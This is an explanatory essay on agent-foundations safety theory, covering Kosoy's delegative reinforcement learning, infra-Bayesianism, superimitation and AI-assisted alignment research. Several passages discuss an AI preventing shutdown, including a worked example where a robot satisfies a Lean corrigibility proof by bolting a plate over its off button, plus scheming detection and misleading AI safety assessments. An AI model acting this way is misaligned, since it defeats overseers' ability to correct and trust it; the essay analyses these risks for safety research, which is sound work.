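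In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Most earlier theory avoided traps either by assuming there were none or by dividing time into episodes. Episodic approaches either reset the environment after each episode or judged the agent only on how well it did from wherever it had ended up. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that the latter standard counts an agent that has already ruined everything as successful, because it can no longer do any better. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed in this way for sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

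Episodes describe much of AI development fairly well, because developers can restart a model that fails in the lab, and can withdraw and retrain many products that fail after release. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell grant that developers could train an agent entirely in a lab where every mistake is recoverable. But they argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, and some mistakes there will be permanent. In a gradual transition, then, most failures end only the current episode, so theorists can concentrate on failures that would rule out any further episodes.

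### Delegating to an advisor

The robot could avoid the trap with help from someone who already knew about it. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, at each step an agent can either act or let a human advisor act instead, choosing from the same actions. The agent sees what the advisor does and what happens next.

Suppose the advisor takes the safe option nine times in ten, presses the good button one time in ten and never presses the bad one. The robot lets the advisor choose each action until the advisor presses a button, which takes ten steps on average. For nine of those steps, the robot earns 0.4 instead of 1, so it loses 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Over a million steps, its expected regret falls from 500,000 to 5.4.

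The robot learns which button is the trap without anyone pressing it, because it knows that the advisor would never press a trap. It can do much better than the advisor, who would average only 0.46 per step acting alone, so copying the advisor or delegating forever would not be enough.

The general theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent considers N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent knows the reward for each state in advance. Under every hypothesis, the advisor has to be what Kosoy calls ε-sane, which means that in every state they

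- never take an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run, and
- take an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

The agent starts by giving all hypotheses equal probability. At the beginning of each interval, it picks one at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it. It delegates to the advisor whenever at least one hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the advisor would never take the planned action. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. The agent can act alone in a state where it has never seen the advisor, as long as all its remaining hypotheses imply that the advisor might take the same action there.

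Kosoy measures time by a horizon H, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. (She discounts a reward n steps away by γⁿ, and H = 1/(1 − γ).) For every hypothesis, the average regret per step is at most

C (N⁶K / H)^(1/4),

where C is a constant and K depends mainly on ε, the number of actions and how costly recoverable mistakes are. To halve this limit, the horizon has to be 16 times longer. The number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many. The agent therefore becomes nearly self-sufficient.

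The number of hypotheses matters far more. With a thousand of them, N⁶ is 10¹⁸, so even if C and K were both 1, the bound would rule nothing out until the horizon exceeded 10¹⁸ steps, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. If a developer accepts an average over the hypotheses, the theorem requires only about N² steps, or a million. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible. The theorem's main achievement is showing that an agent can have a bound at all without resets or an assumption that traps don't exist.

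Some slowness is unavoidable, even without traps. In an example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent has to type a binary password into a terminal and must start again after a mistake. An agent that knows nothing about a 20-digit password needs about half a million attempts on average, or over ten million steps. A bound that covers every such terminal has to allow for this delay, unless the agent has an advisor who knows the password.

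### Unfamiliar situations

Real situations rarely repeat exactly, and nobody can list every hypothesis about the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore design an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those in which it has already received advice.

Suppose an agent can ask a mentor for help, and reusing the mentor's advice from a situation at distance d raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L × d, for some fixed L. If L is 0.5 and two situations are 0.002 apart, reused advice adds at most 0.001 to the risk. Even under this assumption, in the worst case the agent provably either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can provably avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn.

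Their target is also stricter than a small average loss. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. They require the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the number of steps grows, and give an algorithm that achieves this while asking for help less and less often.

The 2025 paper extends the approach to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states and irreversible changes. Plaut and colleagues compare their agent with the mentor, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it isn't guaranteed to approach the best possible performance when the mentor falls short of it. Allowing infinitely many states also makes learning slow. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on average regret after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many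 steps.

### What the advisor has to get right

Kosoy's advisor must never step into a trap, but people take risks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this problem in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. If the advisor plays Russian roulette once and survives, the agent should not conclude that the game is safe and have them play it repeatedly.

A later scheme of Kosoy's, which Byrnes also describes, tolerates some risk. The advisor regularly estimates their own chances of success and failure. Suppose they have a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour. The AI draws five samples from its model of what the advisor might do in that hour, and carries out the one it expects to leave the advisor most optimistic about the task. Even if the AI mistakes every trap for a good idea, the chance of a trap is at most 5%. The AI takes over from the advisor only when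 the expected gain outweighs this added risk. But the advisor now has to estimate their own risks accurately, which is also difficult.

The advisor must be sane in every state, including those the AI has created. A reader of Kosoy's work gave the example of an AI that is partway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to somebody who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem and suggested having the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would learn to continue. An advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of it, so an AI that imitated them would write an explanation first. She had not yet analysed this idea formally.

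The theorem also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it, and that the advisor is available at any step. A surgeon supervising a slow procedure might be available at any step, but a person supervising software that makes thousands of decisions a second could not be, unless the software waited for them.

### Desired properties or likely algorithms

Byrnes contrasts Kosoy's "desiderata-first" approach with a more popular one, which he calls "algorithms-first". Algorithms-first researchers start with an algorithm that might lead to artificial general intelligence, such as a large neural network or something resembling the brain, and try to make it safe. Researchers who follow Kosoy's approach first state precise properties that would make an algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that provably have them.

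Byrnes doesn't think the starting point matters much, because somebody who proves a useful property of an existing algorithm can always call it a desideratum afterwards. He is more worried about the form of the proofs. An AI system with almost any goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. A regret bound would rule out this behavior indirectly, because taking control of the switch would score badly and the agent provably does not score badly. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy. He thinks algorithms with human-level abilities would fail in such ways unless they had some special feature to prevent it. If so, nobody could prove a bound for them without discussing that feature and the failure it prevents.

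Kosoy replied that cryptographers do not list every possible attack but prove, with a lot of hard work, that a protocol resists all attacks within the assumptions of their model. The two positions are compatible, since a short theorem can have a very long proof. Kosoy is describing what the final theorem would state, while Byrnes is describing what its proof would have to deal with.

They also disagree about whether the bounds are relevant to the AI that companies will build. Byrnes pointed out that many learning algorithms don't look Bayesian. Deep Q-learning, for example, trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and keeps no list of hypotheses. He also expects that an AI able to invent new concepts would have to pursue goals within its own thinking, by choosing which ideas to follow up, and that this would be dangerous by default. Kosoy agreed that such an AI would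 need to learn which thoughts are worth having, and said she was trying to formalise that.

On deep Q-learning, she answered that a Bayesian regret bound describes how well an algorithm performs, so the algorithm does not have to be Bayesian internally. She went further and argued that a reinforcement-learning algorithm only counts as reasonable if its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. In her view, deep reinforcement learning satisfies such bounds too, but researchers haven't yet identified the prior or the rate.

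The claim is informative only if the "natural" prior gives reasonable weight to worlds like the real one. If a prior is certain that all actions yield the same reward, every algorithm has zero regret under it. A suitable prior plausibly exists, since deep learning works on so many different problems that its success can hardly be luck. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that networks such as transformers may already learn according to something close to the prior Kosoy is looking for, and that a theory of deep learning could reveal it. She gives this theoretical work a lower priority, partly because many academics already do it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

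Until somebody finds the prior, developers cannot use the claim as a guarantee, because they don't know which environments it covers or how long learning takes in them. As in Nayebi's theorem, a bound on an average can also allow the failures they care about. Suppose a prior assigns 2% probability to CoinRun levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, and each level is worth at most 1. Ignoring the coin in all those levels adds at most 0.02 to an agent's average regret per level. A bound of 0.05 would allow this, even though the agent has learned the wrong goal.

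### Adding a bound to a test

When mistakes are reversible, developers can usually learn more by testing the agent than from a regret bound, because the performance they measure will normally be far better than the bound guarantees. Regret bounds are most useful when a failed test would itself be a disaster.

Even in ordinary cases, a system can do well in training and then go wrong in a new setting, as the CoinRun agent did. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how training data shape neural networks, calls for a better theory of how training affects behaviour in new settings. So does *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute.

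A theorem can cover such settings, but only if its assumptions hold there. Delegative reinforcement learning replaces the question of whether the AI will press the wrong button with the question of whether the advisor ever would, which is sometimes much easier to answer. For example, the medical AI's past prescriptions were consistent with opposite beliefs about patients on a second drug. If its hypotheses disagree about whether a doctor would ever prescribe treatment B to those patients, a delegating version would leave the choice to a doctor. This works well if doctors understand the drug. If nobody does, the doctor may fall into the trap first, and the guarantee no longer applies.

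Developers can test some of the assumptions in advance. They can put advisors in simulations of unfamiliar situations, including ones that an AI has created, and count their mistakes. They can also check whether the AI asks for help at the right moments. But testing cannot show that an advisor never makes a fatal mistake. If an advisor makes none in 3,000 independent trials, developers can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To be useful in practice, a theorem has to tolerate an error rate of that size, as Kosoy's later scheme tries to do.

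Her proposal for an Expanding Safety Envelope is the part of her agenda that most resembles a gradual transition. An agent starts with some actions that people already know are safe. By trying those, it may discover other safe actions, which may in turn reveal more. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the best policy that uses only actions it can discover in this way. A careful company hopes to do something similar when it gives each new model slightly more freedom than the last. A theorem could specify when the evidence from one stage is enough to justify the next. Kosoy warns, however, that with a rich set of hypotheses, the agent could identify new safe actions only approximately, and that guaranteeing optimal behaviour when some risk remains is probably computationally intractable.

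In 2023, she was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. The existing theorems are far from covering a commercial AI system. For now, developers can adopt the design more easily than the guarantee, by building systems that hand over control when plausible explanations disagree about what is safe and measuring how often this happens as the systems improve.

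Another obstacle is the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The button robot satisfies this assumption only because its world contains only buttons. A real AI system cannot hold a complete description of a world that includes itself.

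## Learning with incomplete models and identifying a user's values

Learning theorists use the term realizability for this assumption that the agent's true environment is one of its hypotheses. Without it, learning can fail. Suppose a robot bets on a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 70% of the time. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the evidence favours 70% over 20% by about 800,000 to 1, because 70% fits a little better. If somebody keeps offering the robot a bet that costs 0.65 and pays 1 on heads, it will always accept, and lose 0.15 per bet on average. More flips make it more certain of the 70% hypothesis. Its regret grows in proportion to time, as in a trap, although it has made no irreversible mistake.

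For the coin, the designer could add a third hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that this is impossible for the physical world, because describing it exactly would take far more computation than an agent inside it can perform. Predicting other agents is also difficult. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation finishes. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a solution for Bayesian agents that are part of their environment, but it aims to match the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs and which no computer can calculate.

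### A coin with an unknown bias

Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) took a different approach in the 2020 *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for that option.

Suppose the robot knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. It values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.4 and one that pays 1 on tails at 0.3, using the lowest possible chance of each outcome. It therefore prefers a certain 0.45 to either bet. A Bayesian who considered every value in the range equally likely would put the chance of heads at 0.55 and bet on heads.

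Worst-case values do not add up like ordinary expectations. The worst-case values of the two bets sum to 0.7, but anyone who holds both is sure to receive 1. The robot can use this to beat the certain 0.45 by tossing its own fair coin to decide which side to bet on. Its expected winnings are then 0.5 whatever the bias, as long as nobody can change the bias after the toss.

In general, if Ψ is the set of distributions and f is the payoff, the value is

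E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f],

and the agent chooses the policy for which this is highest. If the set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

Learning from observations takes more care. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, and the robot wins 1 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the robot learns this and must bet on red or blue. The best plan in advance is to bet on blue, because the robot then wins on any blue or yellow ball, and there are 60 of those out of 90 whatever the proportions. If the robot planned to bet on red, it might win on only 30.

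Now the robot learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule and takes the worst case, betting on blue is worth 0, since there may be no blue balls, and betting on red is worth at least 1/3. The robot would then abandon a good plan because of an observation it had already planned for. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by storing, with each distribution, the value the robot would have received in the cases that didn't happen. If there are no blue balls, betting on blue now wins nothing, but the robot had a 2/3 chance of winning on yellow. When the robot counts both, blue is still worth 2/3 and red may be worth only 1/3, so it keeps to its plan.

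### What caution costs

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 lever also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000.

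The researchers made 99% of worlds risky and gave a Bayesian agent a prior that only 1% were. Its median regret was 609.6, and it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to the risk, had a median regret of 9.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well.

When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Pulling the worse lever in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have pulled it about 99 times. The comparison in risky worlds also depended on how inaccurate a prior the researchers gave the Bayesian agent. Their regret figures imply that a Bayesian agent that knew which lever gave the higher reward in safe worlds would have avoided that lever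 if its prior probability of a risky world was above about 4%.

The same agent handled a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a reward of 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing a reward of 1. The agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. Kosoy considers the ability to handle environments that respond to an agent's policy one of the main strengths of infra-Bayesianism, and doesn't see how rival approaches could handle them. But the researchers gave this agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, and that the agent works only on small problems in which the situation never changes.

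### Several partial truths

An agent that always expects the worst can still learn, because several of its hypotheses may be true at once. Suppose the robot considers both "the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7" and "the probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.7", and the probability always stays within the narrower range. Both hypotheses are true, but the second guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.6 for a bet on heads. A robot with low regret under both will eventually average about 0.6 per bet or more, compared with the certain 0.45.

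Appel and Kosoy study this kind of learning in general. In each round, the agent takes an action, observes a result and receives a reward. A hypothesis M gives a set of distributions M(a) for each action a, and nature can choose any of them, even in response to what the agent did earlier. For a household robot, fixed probabilities might describe the objects it lifts, and sets might describe the people around it. The regret after T rounds is

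T × (max over a of min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward]) − the expected total reward,

taken for the least favourable behaviour that M allows. The agent is therefore competing with the best guarantee that M provides, and not with the best action in hindsight.

Whether it can succeed depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy adapt from earlier work by Dylan Foster and colleagues. The coefficient measures roughly how much reward an agent may have to give up because of hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current beliefs, where ε sets how close counts as indistinguishable. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate well enough, its average regret per round goes to zero at a reasonable rate. No algorithm can achieve such a rate if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

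Their agent forms its beliefs by running a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. An algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit reliably until it had more than all the money in the market. That is impossible, so the odds must eventually agree with every true hypothesis. An extra bettor, a pessimist, profits whenever the market expects too much reward. This design comes partly from work by Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning about mathematics, and is a rare case of one agent foundations result being used as a component of another.

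The theory improves some known bounds. For learning in episodes with a finite number of states, the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and the new bound grows roughly as √T. With a hundred times as many episodes, the earlier bound becomes about 22 times as large and the new one about 10 times as large.

Appel and Kosoy don't analyze how much computation their algorithm needs, and they ask whether a fast one could do as well. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) has since studied computation for a related class of problems. The theorem also doesn't cover traps, where an action does lasting harm, because each hypothesis offers the same guarantee in every round. It weakens the realizability assumption but still requires at least one of the agent's sets to contain whatever nature does. A set that contains every possibility always meets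 this requirement, but it gives the agent no guarantee.

### Learning what is allowed

Partial hypotheses don't have to involve probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that predicts a set of possible outcomes. For example, if a car is at rest, physics doesn't determine whether the driver will press the accelerator, but it limits how far the car can move in the next second. Similarly, if a Python file starts with "2=", the next symbol has to be another "=", while several symbols can follow "2==".

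If the learner predicts the set α in situation x, the true hypothesis allows the set h(x) and the outcome is y, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

The learner can therefore be overconfident by leaving out what actually happens, or underconfident by including something that the true hypothesis rules out.

Kosoy proves that, for any class of hypotheses with finitely many outcomes, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N. The √N case doesn't occur in the classical theory, where each situation has one correct answer.

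One of her examples shows where it comes from. There are infinitely many situations, and the outcome has to be 1 in one of them but can be 0 or 1 in all the others. The learner doesn't know which situation is special. Suppose it plays N = 10,000 rounds and predicts "0 or 1" in each situation until it has seen 100 ones and no zeros there, after which it predicts "1". It makes at most 100 underconfident mistakes in the special situation. Each overconfident mistake happens in a different ordinary situation that has already produced 100 ones, so 10,000 rounds allow at most 100 of them. The total is at most 200, or 2√N.

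The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. In Kosoy's plan, it is an early step towards what *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls a frugal compositional language, a way of describing a complicated world in parts so that an agent can still plan in it. A world with 20 objects, each with 10 possible states, has 10²⁰ states, far too many to learn one by one. The new theorem covers only prediction, without actions or rewards. It also assumes that the true rule is among the hypotheses. Kosoy's early attempts to drop that assumption suggest that the classical methods don't work here.

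### Finding the user in the world

Even a perfect learner needs a goal, and Kosoy proposes to provide one through Physicalist Superimitation, which she described in 2023 as still informal. Superimitating someone means pursuing their goals more effectively than they do. An AI that superimitated a doctor would work out what the doctor was trying to achieve and do it better, rather than copy the doctor's mistakes as an imitator would.

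For each hypothesis about the world, the AI would:

1. find all the agents among the programs that the world is running
2. identify one of them as the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one
3. infer the user's utility function

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's version of the user's goals. This specifies what the AI should optimise, but nobody yet has an algorithm for doing so.

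The first step relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's account of a universe without a privileged observer. Learning theorists usually describe the world as a stream of inputs to the agent and prefer hypotheses that make the stream simple. Physicists instead look for simple laws about particles and fields, which would become far more complicated if rewritten as laws about the colours on somebody's retina. Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines which computations a universe runs, and the user would be one of these. Developers therefore wouldn't have to decide whether the user's actions are muscle movements or nerve signals, or worry that the AI had learned to serve the sensors attached to the muscles.

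A second definition, which Kosoy calls the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), picks out which programs are agents. It scores a policy by finding a goal and a set of prior beliefs that explain it. The score is roughly the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well at that goal, minus the length of the description of the goal and beliefs. The measure uses whichever explanation makes this difference largest.

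Suppose a program solves mazes so well that no program shorter than 5,000 bits can match it. If describing the goal of reaching the exit and the relevant beliefs takes 500 bits, the score is 4,500. A goal of "doing exactly what this program does" would explain the program perfectly, but describing that goal takes about as many bits as the program, so this explanation scores about 0. A rock also scores about 0, because a very short program can match it by doing nothing. MEG relies on an observer to rule out contrived goals by choosing the right variables, whereas ADAM penalises them for the length of their descriptions.

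Kosoy has proved a few simple properties of the ADAM measure. For example, a policy's score can't exceed the length of its shortest description by more than a constant. But no general method can calculate the length of a shortest program, so nobody can compute ADAM exactly. It is also unknown whether ADAM would pick out people rather than organs or companies.

Kosoy suggests using cause and effect to identify the user. The AI might start in a room with one person, who reads its screen while it watches them through a camera. The two would then influence each other more quickly and directly than either influenced anyone else. The AI would serve the goals the person had before it began to affect them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they wanted.

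The third step is harder. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its utility function, but she has since noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. Even if one is, behaviour might reveal goals exactly only when the agent is already ideal, and an AI can't improve on an ideal agent. If the user is fallible, errors in the inferred goals could cancel out the benefit of better planning. Kosoy's preferred answer is to give the AI the same goals as the user and much more computing power, but she has no theorem showing that the gain would exceed the error.

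Some people object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values, and that people often correct irrational behaviour once they notice it. This is a good reason to study the simple model first, but it doesn't show that an AI could recover somebody's values from a program as messy as a brain.

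### Agreeing about the world

An AI with the right goals could still do harm if it had strange beliefs. For example, a powerful AI might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, because somebody would have a reason to simulate such an influential system, and then act to please the simulators. Kosoy's formal aim is an AI that maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs, updated on any further evidence the AI has.

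Her answer is the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, under which two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. To simulate the AI convincingly, the simulators would also have to simulate the user, because the AI observes the user closely. The user should therefore consider the simulation about as likely as the AI does. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it is unclear whether people are the kind of agents it describes.

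The framework also places an odd restriction on values, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. If a user thought it was bad to run certain computations, such as a detailed simulation of somebody in pain, the AI would ignore that preference. In a later review of her agenda, Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the framework and pointed to a possible solution that she had summarised only briefly.

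### Starting from trained networks

This work is still very far from language models. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles two levers, the new regret bounds come without a practical algorithm, and no one has tested any step of Physicalist Superimitation on a trained network. Kosoy plans to move from informal models to toy models and then to semi-realistic ones, which she defines as models that people could conceivably implement in a utopian scenario, such as a century without any other AI progress. The final system might have formally verified code or only loosely follow the theory, and she doesn't yet know how much it would resemble deep learning.

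In its research area on learning theory, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from existing networks. Infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. The institute wants researchers to explain which of these functions training selects, and how choices such as the learning rate or the order of the data affect the result. It also asks whether developers could predict that a model is about to become less honest by tracking a few statistics during training, and whether anyone can prove a limit on how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints as developers continue to fine-tune it.

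Theorists can get feedback on such questions now by making a prediction, training a model and checking whether it behaves as predicted. This suits a gradual transition much better than a plan whose parts are mainly useful together. But the institute's programme also needs definitions. For example, one of its open problems is to find a measurable sign that a network has a hidden objective that differs from the one its developers trained it for, and researchers can't validate such a sign without deciding what counts as an objective.

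Another open problem connects the two programmes. The problem is to find a language of hypotheses that favours simple explanations and in which planning takes a practical amount of computation, so that proofs about alignment could apply to agents on the hardware that leading companies use. UK AISI cites Kosoy for this problem and knows of no earlier work on it. Anyone who found such a language would still have to show that the networks those companies train behave like the agents in the proofs.

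## Setting targets for AI-assisted research

Kosoy and UK AISI have both published open problems that hardly anyone is working on. AI systems may be able to work on some of them. AI-assisted research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of alignment research under human direction, would give agent foundations a role even if nobody finished the theory first.

Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could be worth having, because people could prompt future AI systems to continue it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about which problems matter. Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to work on theory that people alone could not make practical for decades. He had agent foundations particularly in mind, since interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

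Ryan Kidd made a different claim in 2024, that existing theory would help human overseers to ground and evaluate alignment research done by AI systems. He imagined a world in which developers have built AI systems that can do this research, and a moratorium on superintelligence gives the systems time to work on the remaining problems.

Nesov's argument requires somebody to have written down a question, and Kidd's requires people who can judge an answer. Natural latents can illustrate both. Wentworth and Lorell have not proved that any actual training method favours natural latents, but because they wrote the problem down, somebody can ask an AI system to work on it, which is Nesov's point. Suppose that an AI system reports that it has found another network's concept of honesty. An overseer who doesn't know the theory can ask little more than whether the explanation sounds right, while one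 who does can ask how the system divided the data into parts and how large the mediation and redundancy errors were.

Either claim could fail without the other. If AI systems choose good problems unaided, people won't need to direct them but will still need to check their work. And if the answers use concepts that nobody has studied, existing theory may be no help with them, even if it shaped the questions.

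### Discounts and doubts

One critic of Nesov's argument agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed, without giving a calculation, that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. The work takes time that people could otherwise spend testing current systems or working on governance. Taken literally, the guess means that theory must be worth ten times as much as these alternatives on long timelines to be worth as much as them on short ones.

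The critic also worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and suggested giving AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. The worry is reasonable, since Wentworth and Kosoy have each conceded that one of their early claims was too strong or false as stated. An AI system that took over either agenda too early would have started from a mistake, although it might have found the mistake sooner.

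Motivated reasoning is another concern. People who have spent years on slow theoretical work have an obvious interest in an argument that it is still worth doing even if timelines are short. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Kidd's debate opponent thought that overseeing AI research was the most persuasive case for agent foundations, but hesitated to bet on it and preferred to put off slow research until people know they have time for it. The strength of this case depends largely on two things that nobody has measured: whether the remaining work needs conceptual breakthroughs or mostly a lot of labour with existing concepts, and how quickly people's ability to oversee research declines once AI systems' concepts go beyond those that people have developed.

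### What people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People can measure some results with a single number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Most science has no such number, but researchers can check it with experiments and with formal methods such as mathematical proof. People can evaluate what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the future, only by thinking and arguing about it. He considers their record of evaluating such work fairly weak, because disagreements about it are so widespread and persistent.

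Agent foundations includes work on both sides of this line. People can check a proof formally, but Carlsmith counts understanding agency and formalising concepts as conceptual research. He would automate experimental work first, then use it to test ways of evaluating conceptual research, such as debates between AI systems. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances of this kind, but he assumes they will need some to get all the way to a safe superintelligence.

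Research questions can also move from conceptual to empirical. Carlsmith defines research as conceptual only if no experiment can test it before people have to rely on it. Goal misgeneralisation was conceptual in this sense until Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. In a gradual transition, more ideas have time to become testable.

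Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. An AI system may also make mistakes that no person would make, or argue in concepts that no person can follow. In most fields, later work eventually exposes such errors, but a company might rely on a wrong safety assessment and deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

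They also worry about how people add up evidence. Suppose ten AI-written papers each test whether a new system is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Each paper's test always passes a safe system and passes a scheming one half the time. If the papers are independent, ten passes multiply the odds that the system is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But suppose all ten rely on the same definition of scheming, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and every system passes if the definition is wrong. Ten passes then multiply the odds by only about 10. An hour spent on the definition might therefore help much more than an eleventh paper, which would add almost nothing.

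### A correct proof about a steel plate

A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, can verify every step of a proof, but it can't verify that a definition captures what people meant by it.

Suppose that developers have fitted the robot with a shutdown button and want a proof that it is corrigible. An AI system proposes that a policy π is corrigible if, for every history h that can occur when the robot follows π,

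pressed(h) ⟹ π(h) = off.

Under the definition, the robot switches itself off if anyone has pressed the button. The AI system then supplies a policy and a Lean proof that the policy meets the definition. The policy meets it by first bolting a steel plate over the button so that nobody can press it.

As long as nobody can reach the button before the plate is on, no history under this policy contains a press, so the condition never applies and the policy satisfies it automatically. The theorem "this robot is corrigible" therefore has a valid proof of a few lines, which Lean accepts, even though the robot has prevented anyone from turning it off.

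If the developers added a rule that the robot must not make people less likely to switch it off, the rule would forbid it from being useful, because people have less reason to switch off a robot that mops well. The developers want to permit good mopping and forbid steel plates, and probably forbid flattering the owner too. To write such a rule, they need an account of which kinds of influence are legitimate. Lean can check what follows from that account once somebody has written it.

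### Proofs by the hundred

Theorists report mixed results from working with AI. In March 2026, Wentworth wrote that Lorell tries to hand work to language models at least once a day on average. He found the models most useful as a better search engine, for finding known facts relevant to a problem. They very often wrote useful code, and occasionally completed a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. For anything novel, he found them almost always useless, because they produced relevant-sounding nonsense. This is the experience of only two people, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

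Mathematics has changed quickly in the meantime. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

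Some of the results have been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results were released without full verification. International Business Times reports that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains, and the company revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses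 and citations.

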